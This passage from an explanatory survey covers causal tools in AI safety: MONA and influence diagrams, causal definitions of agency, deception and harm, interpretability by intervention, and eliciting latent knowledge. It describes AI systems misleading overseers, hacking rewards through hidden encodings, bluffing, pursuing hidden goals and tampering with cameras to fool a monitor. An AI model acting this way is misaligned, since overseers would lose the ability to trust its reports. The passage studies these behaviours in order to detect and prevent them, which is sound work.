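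Still, the diagrams explain two of MONA's weaknesses. The path from the action to the overseer's approval remains, so the agent can have an incentive to mislead the overseer about what it is doing now. The theorem also assumes that no path leads from later events to the approval. Farquhar and colleagues added such a path in the loan task by feeding each summary to a frozen copy of the model and using the success of the copy's decision as the approval. The agent learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, which influenced the copy's decision, so the reward hack returned even though training still optimized only one step ahead.

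### Where the diagrams can mislead

Everitt and colleagues report a proof that one can't infer an agent's incentives without knowing the causal relationships in the environment, so somebody has to supply the graph. Designers are better placed to do this than epidemiologists in one respect, since they choose what the agent sees and what earns it reward. But they know much less about how the agent's actions affect people.

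A causal diagram can hide an important incentive if it leaves out an arrow. Suppose the company with the redesigned recommender retrains its model of users every week on their latest clicks. The posts shown this week then influence next week's model, and through it next week's predicted clicks. If the system is trained to maximise its total reward over several weeks, it again has an incentive to change people's opinions, which a diagram of a single week would not show.

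Too many arrows cause the opposite problem, because the test then shows a possible incentive on nearly every variable. An assistant that can send email and write code, for example, can affect almost anything, and almost anything might affect its reward, so nearly every variable would lie on a path from its decision to its utility. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and that the diagrams don't handle causal relationships that change over time well. The tests are most informative when a designer has cut a path and wants to confirm that no other path remains.

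The definitions also assume that the agent behaves optimally. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) acknowledges that an agent's behaviour depends on details such as the training algorithm, but argues that leaving them out reveals general patterns to expect as systems become more intelligent. Assuming optimality is reasonable when warning about possible behaviour, since a more capable agent is more likely to find and use whatever path exists. It gives less assurance that an agent is safe, because a suboptimal agent may do things that no optimal agent would.

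A more serious problem, which assistance games share, is that a trained network may not pursue its training objective. During training, the redesigned recommender's predicted clicks might match real clicks almost perfectly. The network could then come to pursue real clicks instead, since nothing in its training would have distinguished the two. The designers' diagram would show no path from influenced opinions to utility, but a diagram of the network's actual goal would. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA has a similar limitation. It removes the reward for multi-step hacks but can't stop a model from attempting them for reasons it acquired elsewhere.

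An agent can also do harm that it has no incentive to do, as the drifting preferences in the simulated platform show. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Cutting the path therefore rules out intentional harm if the agent actually has that utility, but it does not prevent side effects.

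### Use by AI companies

In an April post on safety, Google DeepMind (2025) described MONA as research towards AI systems whose long-term planning people can understand. No leading AI company, including Google DeepMind, has publicly reported using MONA, path-specific objectives or causal influence diagrams to train a released model in 2025 or 2026. Some may have tried these approaches privately, since companies publish little about how they train models.

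The usual way of training a chatbot on human ratings already resembles MONA, because the model learns to earn people's approval for one response at a time. But companies increasingly train agents on long tasks and reward them for the final result, which strengthens the incentives MONA was designed to remove. A company that used MONA for these agents would have to accept somewhat lower measured performance to prevent reward hacks it might never have noticed.

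## Causal definitions of agency, deception and harm

A causal influence diagram has to specify which parts of a system are agents, and most people who draw one assume the answer. The diagram may show that a system could gain by influencing a person, but not whether that influence would deceive or harm them. Since 2022, several teams have used structural causal models to define "agent", "deceive" and "harm" precisely enough that one could in principle test for them.

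### What makes something an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

In their ordinary case, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and one time in four it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3, so the mouse goes right. If we put the cheese on the left nine times in ten and give the mouse time to learn this, it will start going left. It will also change direction if we make the ice so slippery that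 the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

To turn this idea into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues pair every variable with a second one that represents the rule producing its value. The mouse's move is paired with its strategy, and its final position with the slipperiness of the ice. An experimenter changes one rule, lets the system learn of the change, and sees which other rules change in response. If a strategy changes when the effects of its actions change, it belongs to an agent.

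The same experiments can distinguish what the agent wants from what it uses as a means. If the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depended on where it ended up, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only because of the cheese.

Thermostats are a harder case. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn the heater on when the room was cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together form an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. A trained policy with fixed weights generally isn't an agent, but the training process that produced it is, because training in a different world would have produced a different policy.

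A released language model also has fixed weights, but it can adapt its behavior when its prompt describes a change in the world. It may pass the test for some changes and fail it for others, so the result will depend on which changes the tester tries.

The result also depends on which variables are in the model. If the experimenter leaves out what an agent ultimately wants, the procedure will identify a means as the goal. The procedure also assumes that separate agents want different things, so it wrongly treats the person and the robot in an assistance game, who share the same reward, as a single agent.

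Kenton and colleagues tried the definition only on worked examples, but one of these exposed a problem in the working group's earlier analysis. According to that analysis, the redesigned recommender, which maximises predicted clicks, had no incentive to change people's opinions. But if it learns its model of users from their past clicks, as is common, a change in how people react to posts will change its predictions and therefore its strategy. By the new definition, the recommender may then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the diagrams' incentive tests are reliable only when nothing except the agents' decision rules adapts to changes elsewhere.

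### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues proposed a score for how strongly a system pursues a given goal. The score measures how much better one can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues that goal than by guessing at random. It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps to predict what it does.

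To make the prediction, they consider systems that pursue the goal with varying competence but are otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, such a system takes action a with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of a)

If β is zero, it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best action. The score uses the value of β that fits the observed behaviour best:

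score = average of log P(chosen action) − log(1 / number of actions)

Suppose a mouse can see which of two sides the cheese is on and goes there 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting model gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing it is log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always went to the other side would score the same, because its behaviour is just as predictable.

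MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score is zero for any goal the system can't affect. They tested it in a small grid where an agent has to reach a target without being blown off a cliff. The more often the agent moved at random, the lower it scored. An agent that still behaved optimally also scored lower when they enlarged the target from one square to four, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence of trying to reach it.

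A system is harder to score when it has many possible goals. If we allow any goal, including the goal of doing exactly what the system does, every system that never randomises gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. Researchers have to choose outcomes in the world instead, and the score may be misleadingly low if the system is pursuing an outcome they left out.

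The score also mixes up trying with succeeding, since a clumsy mouse that badly wants cheese gets the same score as a skilful one that is only mildly interested. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

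Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, and the model measures blocks well enough to reach 17 cm, but it builds a 16.5 cm tower. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that was worse at measuring could build a lower tower and still score 1.

It is difficult to find out what a model could do at full ability, so Everitt and colleagues gave each model the parts of the task separately. To test measuring, for example, they asked it only for the height of one block, which was between 5 and 10 cm. Each reading had a random error of about 10 percent, and the model could take any number of readings. They recorded its errors and simulated how tall a tower it would build if it measured every block this accurately during the full task.

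They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Besides the tallest-tower task, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while random events disrupted their moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but most models fell clearly short on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

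In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 10.17 and 10.29 cm for two of them. The measurements had errors of about 1 cm, so these readings can't show which block is taller. The model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it didn't, and it built a poor pair of towers.

Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. The length of the conversation usually wasn't the cause either, because Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score measures a real trait. But all the tasks used blocks, and the researchers left out models that reason before answering, because these often invented the results of their own actions. Stronger models have since replaced all eight models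 tested, so the scores are out of date.

The test also measures only how hard a model works at the goal in its prompt. A model that stops taking measurements early may be making little effort, or it may be pursuing another goal acquired in training, such as keeping its answers short. A low score therefore shouldn't reassure anyone worried about hidden goals.

### Intention and deception

Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt and two colleagues gave a causal definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). To deceive, in their sense, is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Because nobody can look up what an AI believes or intends, they defined both by behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise the definitions as follows:

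- An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it was false.
- An agent intends to cause an outcome if it would have been content with a different policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.
- One agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the statement, and the deceiver does not believe it.

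Their ordinary example is a bluff. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. The defender either holds its position or retreats. An attacker sees that choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the defender is weak. The defender gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 point for holding if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

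The defender's best policy is always to hold its position, and the attacker's is to attack only if the defender retreats. A weak defender gets 2 points if it holds its position but only 1 if it retreats, because the attacker then attacks. When a weak defender holds its position, the attacker believes that it is strong, because the attacker acts as it would if it had seen that the defender was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that the defender was weak. The defender intends this, because if the attacker were certain not to attack, a weak defender would rather retreat and get 3 points. The defender does not itself believe that it is strong, since it would hold its position whatever it saw, so all the conditions for deception are met.

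The weak defender has observed that it is weak, but it doesn't count as believing this either. A behavioural test can detect only the beliefs that an agent acts on, and the observation makes no difference to what the defender does.

Insurance is a harder case for the definition. A homeowner buys fire insurance, as she would if she knew her house was going to burn down, and she wouldn't buy it if she knew it wasn't. By the definition above, she therefore believes her house will burn down. If an honest insurer wins her business with a discount, it has intentionally caused her decision. It doesn't believe the house will burn, so if the house doesn't burn, the insurer counts as deceiving her. The mistake comes from treating belief as all or nothing. The homeowner thinks a fire is unlikely but too costly to ignore, which an influence diagram could represent with a probability and a utility.

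Ward and his colleagues also experimented with language models whose goal was to be evaluated as truthful. That goal can reward a false answer whenever the evaluator is mistaken. They reported that they could reduce deception by using graphical criteria, which identify where it is possible in a causal diagram.

Sahbane and colleagues compared two remedies in small games. The path-specific method cuts the path from the deceiver's action to the other player's decision, while a "shield" rejects any new policy that meets the definition of deception. In the bluffing game, both methods produced the best honest policy. In another game, an adviser earned points only by influencing someone else's bet, and could sometimes earn more by misleading them. With the path cut, the adviser had no reason to say anything useful and learned nothing, while the shielded adviser learned to be honest and helpful.

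The shield is better because it prohibits deception rather than all influence, and a useful assistant has to influence people. But it checked every possible situation, which is feasible only in tiny games. It also needs a policy already known to be honest, and in these experiments the other player's strategy never changed.

### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm an action does to someone as how much better off they would have been if the agent had taken a default action instead. If they would have been worse off, the harm is zero:

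harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

In their main example, half the patients with a disease die if nobody treats them. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. With no treatment as the default and survival worth 1, the results are:

| | Survival | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
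| Cures 60%, otherwise does nothing | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Cures 80%, otherwise kills | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The harm is 0.1 because half of the 20 percent of patients killed by the treatment would have recovered without it. A system that maximises survival could choose either treatment, but a doctor would prefer the one that kills nobody. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ sets the weight given to avoiding harm.

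Harm defined this way is counterfactual, which puts it on the top rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. A randomised trial would show 80 percent survival for either treatment and 50 percent for none. With those results, a treatment's harm could be anywhere from 0, if all the patients who died after taking it would have died anyway, to 0.2, if they would all have recovered without it. Choosing a number within that range requires a causal model of how individual patients respond.

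Richens and colleagues applied their definition to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with a dose of zero as the default. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90 percent and the average benefit by only 2 percent. Harm here means only that a patient's symptoms would have improved more without the drug, so it excludes side effects. The estimate of harm depends on the model's assumption about how the same patient would have responded to another dose, which nobody can observe.

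They also proved a theorem about objectives that depend only on what was done and what happened, as the rewards in ordinary machine learning do. Under mild assumptions about what the user wants, for every such objective there is some change in the environment after which maximising it leads to needless harm, even if the system retrains. Harm is needless here if another action would be at least as useful and less harmful. No list of penalties for bad outcomes can therefore replace counterfactual reasoning in every environment, though the theorem doesn't show that such changes are likely.

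### Two sufficient causes

Comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened fails to identify harm when something else was about to cause the same result. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) takes an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the comparison implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

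Beckers and colleagues replace the comparison with Halpern's definition of an actual cause, which lets us hold some variables at their actual values when we ask whether the outcome would have been different. Batman was already dead, so the cannonball did not kill him. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

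They count an event as harm only if it caused an outcome rather than a better one, and that outcome is worse than a default level of utility. For example, a waiter is worse off if a diner leaves no tip, but whether the diner has harmed him depends on the default. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, the default includes the tip, so the diner has harmed the waiter. In a country where nobody expects a tip, the diner has only failed to benefit him.

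Richens and colleagues handle cases where either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm by following only some causal paths. In their version, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Alice's theft affects Bob directly, but it also stops Eve. They ignore the path through Eve, so Bob would have kept his clubs if Alice had left them alone, which means she harmed him.

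Each side has a good objection to the other. Beckers and colleagues object that no principled rule determines which paths to choose, so a modeller can choose whichever ones give the desired answer. Richens and colleagues reply with the example of a soldier drowning in a river while two enemy snipers watch him. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper shoots the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier. Beckers and colleagues' definition therefore implies that the officer harmed him, even though nothing the officer could have done would have kept him alive.

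They also give two cases that suggest no formula based on causal structure alone can define harm. In one, a thief steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents a better thief from stealing two. In the other, someone shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death. The two cases have the same causal diagram and the same ranking of outcomes, but most people would say the thief harmed Bob and might not say the shooter did. Richens and colleagues separate the cases by choosing different paths, and Beckers and colleagues could separate them by choosing different defaults. Either choice is a moral judgment that a person has to make before applying the mathematics.

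An example from Beckers and colleagues shows how the verdict depends on that judgment. A self-driving car detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in 8 seconds. The manufacturer's rules allow a driver 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a fence without alerting the driver, Bob, and injures him less badly than the collision would have. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but prevented something worse, which Beckers and colleagues call harm but not "strict" harm. Bob says that he would have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. If alerting him was an option and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Under the definition by Richens and colleagues, the same dispute arises over the default action, because the harm is zero if the default is to do nothing and positive if the default is to alert Bob.

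### Applying the definitions to deployed systems

These definitions are easiest to apply in a simulation, where a tester can rerun the same situation with one thing changed. Testers can do something similar with a language model by editing its prompt. To find out whether a model acting as a sales assistant believes that a product is faulty, for instance, they could show it inspection reports with different results and see whether its advice changes. But deception also requires the customer to have a false belief, and testers can't put a real customer through the same situation again with one thing changed.

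Harm is harder still to measure. Suppose a chatbot gives someone medical advice and they become ill. The default could be a refusal to answer, the first page of search results or the advice of a competent doctor, and the chatbot might have done harm compared with the doctor but not compared with the refusal. Once the default is chosen, measuring harm also requires a causal model of what this person would have done next. Causation under Halpern's definition is also slow to compute in large models. Beckers and colleagues expect that real disputes will involve only a few variables, which is plausible for a car crash but less so for a chatbot's influence on its users. A guardrail such as Bengio's has to estimate the probability of harm before every action, so it would need both the default and the causal model in advance.

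Goal-directedness is the causally defined concept closest to practical testing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) first tests an agent's capabilities and then changes its environment in controlled ways. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. It is unclear whether any company or government evaluator routinely used this or any other causal definition in its tests by 2026.

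Behaviour may not be enough to identify a goal, since two goals that produce the same behaviour in every test can lead to different behaviour later. MacDermott and colleagues suggested that examining a network's internals might show which outcomes it pursues in a way that still holds when the environment changes, but in 2024 they thought the methods were too immature. The 2026 evaluation took a first step by testing whether information about the goal could be read from the agent's internal activity before and after it reasoned.

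## Testing what a neural network computes by intervening on it

An agent's behaviour is often not enough to determine which goal or world model it uses, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the network and try to explain in understandable terms how it turns inputs into outputs. Many of them now use Pearl's idea of intervention.

A neural network is an unusually good subject for causal experiments. Unlike a doctor with a patient, a researcher can run a network twice on the same sentence and change a single internal number the second time. Each intervention takes only a line of code. The researcher can also read all the weights, and so knows the network's equations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that we already have every low-level causal fact about a network. But facts about billions of numbers don't help anyone understand what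 the network is doing.

Many researchers relied on probes before they used interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural, from the network's internal activity. Probing measures association, the bottom rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it.

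### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that doesn't. James Robins and Sander Greenland described it in 1992, and Pearl gave it general definitions in 2001. In Pearl's example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their disease. The drug's direct effect is how it would change the disease if each patient took as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Its indirect effect is how the disease would change if patients didn't get the drug but took as much aspirin as they would have taken on it.

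The direct and indirect effects don't have to add up to the total effect. Suppose the mediator z always equals the treatment x, and x changes from 0 to 1. If the outcome is 2x + 3z, the total effect is 5, of which 2 is direct and 3 is indirect. If the outcome is x times z, the total effect is 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both zero because changing only x or only z leaves the product at 0.

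Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, were the first to use this method on language models. They looked for the parts of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, responsible for stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. After the words "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. The total effect, which is the proportional increase in this ratio, was about 93.

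To find out how much of this passed through a particular neuron, they ran the model with the following combinations:

| Run | Word in the sentence | Value of the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | nurse | as for "nurse" |
| Total effect | man | as for "man" |
| Direct effect | man | as for "nurse" |
| Indirect effect | nurse | as for "man" |

The last two runs combine two situations that could never occur together in a patient, but running them in a network takes no more effort than the first two.

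Across 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, Vig and colleagues found an average total effect of 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the effect came from training. In a second experiment, they used sentences in which "she" or "he" could refer to either of two people, and intervened on the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Changing 10 heads had as much effect as changing all 144, and the first six heads their search selected were in the fourth and fifth of the model's 12 layers. The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised the researchers because the network is far from linear.

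The measure captures both stereotypes and ordinary grammar. If a model had no bias, the ratio for "nurse" would be 1, but replacing "nurse" with "man" would still raise it to about 13. Some of the neurons identified in the first experiment may therefore handle grammatical gender rather than stereotypes. Mediation analysis can also show that a component affects the output without showing what it computes.

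Most of the team worked on language processing and borrowed the method, though Daniel Nevo is a causal inference statistician. The approach spread quickly. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) traces several common techniques to the same logic, including activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a network into another. Asiaee works in a biostatistics department, so some of the research on neural networks now comes from statistics.

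### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a relation in which a simple causal model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a more detailed one. Geiger, Lu and colleagues used it to test hypotheses about what a network computes in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). They illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers, a + b + c. One hypothesis is that the network computes a + b, stores the result somewhere, and then adds c.

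To test the hypothesis, we give the network the input (1, 2, 3), for which it outputs 6. We also run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the internal state at the place where we think it stores a + b. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the state at that place with the recorded one. This is an interchange intervention. In the simple model, the stored sum changes from 3 to 9 while c stays at 3, so the network should now output 12. Other outputs would suggest other contents:

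| What the copied state holds | New output |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |
| One of the three numbers | 9 |
| The sum of two of the numbers | 12 |
| The sum of all three | 15 |

An output of 12 doesn't prove the hypothesis, because a state that held a + c would also give 12 (4 + 6 + 2). Copying the state from (4, 5, 9) instead would distinguish the two possibilities, since a + b would still give 12 but a + c would give 15. With single-digit numbers, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs. If the network matches the simple model's prediction for every pair, and also when we swap the state that holds c, then the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network.

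In general, let L be the network, H the simple model, and i an intervention on the network. A function ω translates i into an intervention on the simple model, and a function τ translates the network's state into values of the simple model's variables. H is an abstraction of L if, for every permitted intervention,

τ(result of running L with i) = result of running H with ω(i)

Researchers rarely find a perfect match, so they usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the simple model predicts.

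**A sum spread over two neurons.** Networks seldom represent a concept with a single neuron. Suppose one neuron holds h₁ = (a + b) + 2c, another holds h₂ = c, and the output is h₁ − h₂. On the input (a, b, c) = (1, 2, 3), h₁ is 9 and h₂ is 3. On (4, 5, 6), h₁ is 21, and copying that value into the first run gives 21 − 3 = 18, which matches nothing in the table. But the combination h₁ − 2h₂ equals a + b. If we change that combination from 3 to 9 in the first run and leave c alone, h₁ becomes 15 and the output is 12, which is 9 + 3.

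*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, which Geiger's group published in 2023, introduced distributed alignment search, a method that learns such combinations automatically. In its main test, a network saw two pairs of objects and had to judge whether the objects in each pair were the same or different, and whether the two answers agreed. No set of neurons matched the obvious algorithm, but a match appeared once the researchers rotated the axes along which they measured the neurons' activity. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues then applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. When asked if a price lay between two limits, Alpaca compared it with each limit separately.

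The 2021 study used a harder test, with pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The task was to classify whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. BERT, a language model from Google, got 88 percent right, while an older kind of network got 46 percent. Geiger and colleagues suspected that BERT did better because it compared the sentences phrase by phrase, as a logician would. Among 1,000 examples, they looked for the largest group in which every swap had the predicted effect. For almost every type of phrase, they found a substantial group for BERT and a much smaller one for the older network. So BERT was using something like this method, but only on part of the data.

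They also compared the swaps with probes. In nearly every part of BERT they examined, the probes found information about how the objects of the two sentences were related, but the swaps showed that only a few of those parts used it.

Causal abstraction came from causal inference. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues presented an early version at the UAI conference in 2017, and Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, who later helped define harm, refined it in 2019. Among the researchers who applied it to neural networks, Thomas Icard and Duligur Ibeling had also helped prove the causal hierarchy theorem, while Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts came from research on language.

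### Can any network match any algorithm?

The translation between network and algorithm is a weak point of the method. It was a simple subtraction in the adding example, but the definition doesn't require it to be simple. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. They come from machine learning and language research, and they used the method's own causal definitions to criticise it.

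The theorem needs a few further assumptions. The two most important are that different inputs always produce different internal states, and that every possible output has some internal state that produces it. A complicated translation can then act as a lookup table. It identifies the two inputs from their internal states, computes what the algorithm would output after the swap, and picks an internal state that makes the network produce that output. The network then appears to follow the algorithm, even though the translation did the computation.

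Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used incomplete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With a flexible translation, they matched a sensible algorithm for this task perfectly to language models whose weights were still random. They also matched it, less accurately, to trained models that were too small to have learned the task. Since these models couldn't do the task, a match found this way doesn't show that a network uses the algorithm.

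But the match broke down on names they had not used to fit the translation. A translation that had found how the network represents the order of names should work for any name, so testing on new names is a practical way to detect a false match. Translations restricted to rotations also gave more sensible results. As one model learned the task, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's, whereas the most flexible translation was nearly perfect from the start.

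Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that "this network implements that algorithm" means little until someone specifies which translations between the two are allowed. The philosopher John Searle had raised the same problem much earlier, arguing that, on a loose enough definition, the wall behind him was running a word processor. Geiger and colleagues propose to judge a translation by whether it generalises and helps predict what the network will do. They also note that small networks trained to repeat sequences store a causally important variable in a form that linear translations miss, but that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that does this.

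This is a reasonable defence, and most researchers use linear translations. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in November, in *Parasite Features*, that linear translations can mislead too. They imagine a language model that correctly makes verbs agree with their subjects, and add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no connections to the rest of the network. A linear translation can make it look as though the subject's gender controls whether the verb is "is" or "are", even though the neuron can't affect anything.

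For example, suppose the extra neuron g is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and let n control the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if it is positive. "The man next to the counter" gives g = −3 and n = −1, and "the woman next to the counter" gives g = 3 and n = −1. If we use the new axes u = g + n and v = g − n, then n = (u − v)/2. The man has u = −4 and v = −2, while the woman has u = 2. If we copy the woman's u into the man's sentence, n becomes (2 + 2)/2 = 2, and the model continues "the man next to the counter" with "are". The swap changed the verb only because u combines g, which has no effect on the verb, with n, which controls it.

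Trained networks contain plenty of information that they don't use for the task at hand, even though nobody builds idle neurons into them. Sutter and colleagues found such false features in pretrained models, for both grammar and two-digit addition, using translations only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing the intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

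### Several explanations for the same network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether, by the field's own standards, a network has only one correct explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ. Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 without the second or the second is 1 without the first. These algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

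The network was small enough for the researchers to check every circuit, meaning every part that might compute XOR by itself. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly, and these had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates. They also started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

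Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons.

This non-uniqueness differs from the kind that troubled Pearl. In the smoking example, two causal models fit the same records because nobody had done the experiment. Méloux and colleagues could do every experiment and knew the network's equations exactly, so more data would not help them choose between simplified descriptions of it. XOR is also an extreme case, since with only four possible inputs there are few ways to tell two explanations apart.

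Méloux and colleagues, who work on language and machine learning rather than causal inference, discuss whether this matters. If people want explanations in order to predict and control a network, several can be equally good. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe systems in different terms but predict the same results. This answer is less reassuring for safety, because two explanations that have matched on every test so far may still predict different behavior in a new situation, and an inspector looking for hidden deception wants to know which is right.

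In 2026, researchers were still studying whether the problem is as bad in language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined groups of neurons that seemed responsible for answers to ordinary questions, testing every subset of each group in models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a trade-off in five models. Circuits made of large components were consistent for a given task but largely the same for unrelated tasks, so they are too coarse to explain how a model does a particular task. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks but were also inconsistent within a task, which makes them too fine to describe the task in general.

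The researcher's choices add to the uncertainty. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysis choices and found that the circuit explanations changed with them. The resulting circuits weren't interchangeable, so they can't all describe the same mechanism. This matters for any regulator who might accept a circuit as evidence about a model.

Other work in 2026 tried to make the method more precise. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, replace the single accuracy score with a map of where an explanation holds. They separate the inputs for which swaps have the predicted effect from the rest, then look for what distinguishes the two groups. This is more useful than knowing only that an explanation holds for, say, 70 percent of inputs. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) removes the need to guess beforehand which algorithm the network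 implements. It proves that, for systems with a certain simple structure, an existing causal discovery algorithm can find a causal abstraction without such a guess, and tests this on a network that does arithmetic. This extends the kind of search begun by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines to neural networks.

### Translating a machine's model into a person's

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, used Bayesian networks to describe a similar translation problem. They are AI safety researchers who found the networks a convenient way to picture beliefs. Suppose that one system, the predictor, forecasts what security cameras will show, and another chooses actions whose forecasts look good. The second system might choose to tamper with the cameras. The forecast video would then look fine, even though the predictor's internal state would contain the information that the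 cameras are wrong.

Their main example is a vault that protects a diamond. They propose training a third system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. To see what could go wrong, they imagine that the person and the predictor each reason with a Bayesian network. The person's network has a few familiar variables, such as the diamond and the camera image. The predictor's is much larger and may have no variable that corresponds to "diamond". People and neural networks may not reason this way, but this simple case lets them describe a failure exactly, and a training method that fails here can't be trusted in general.

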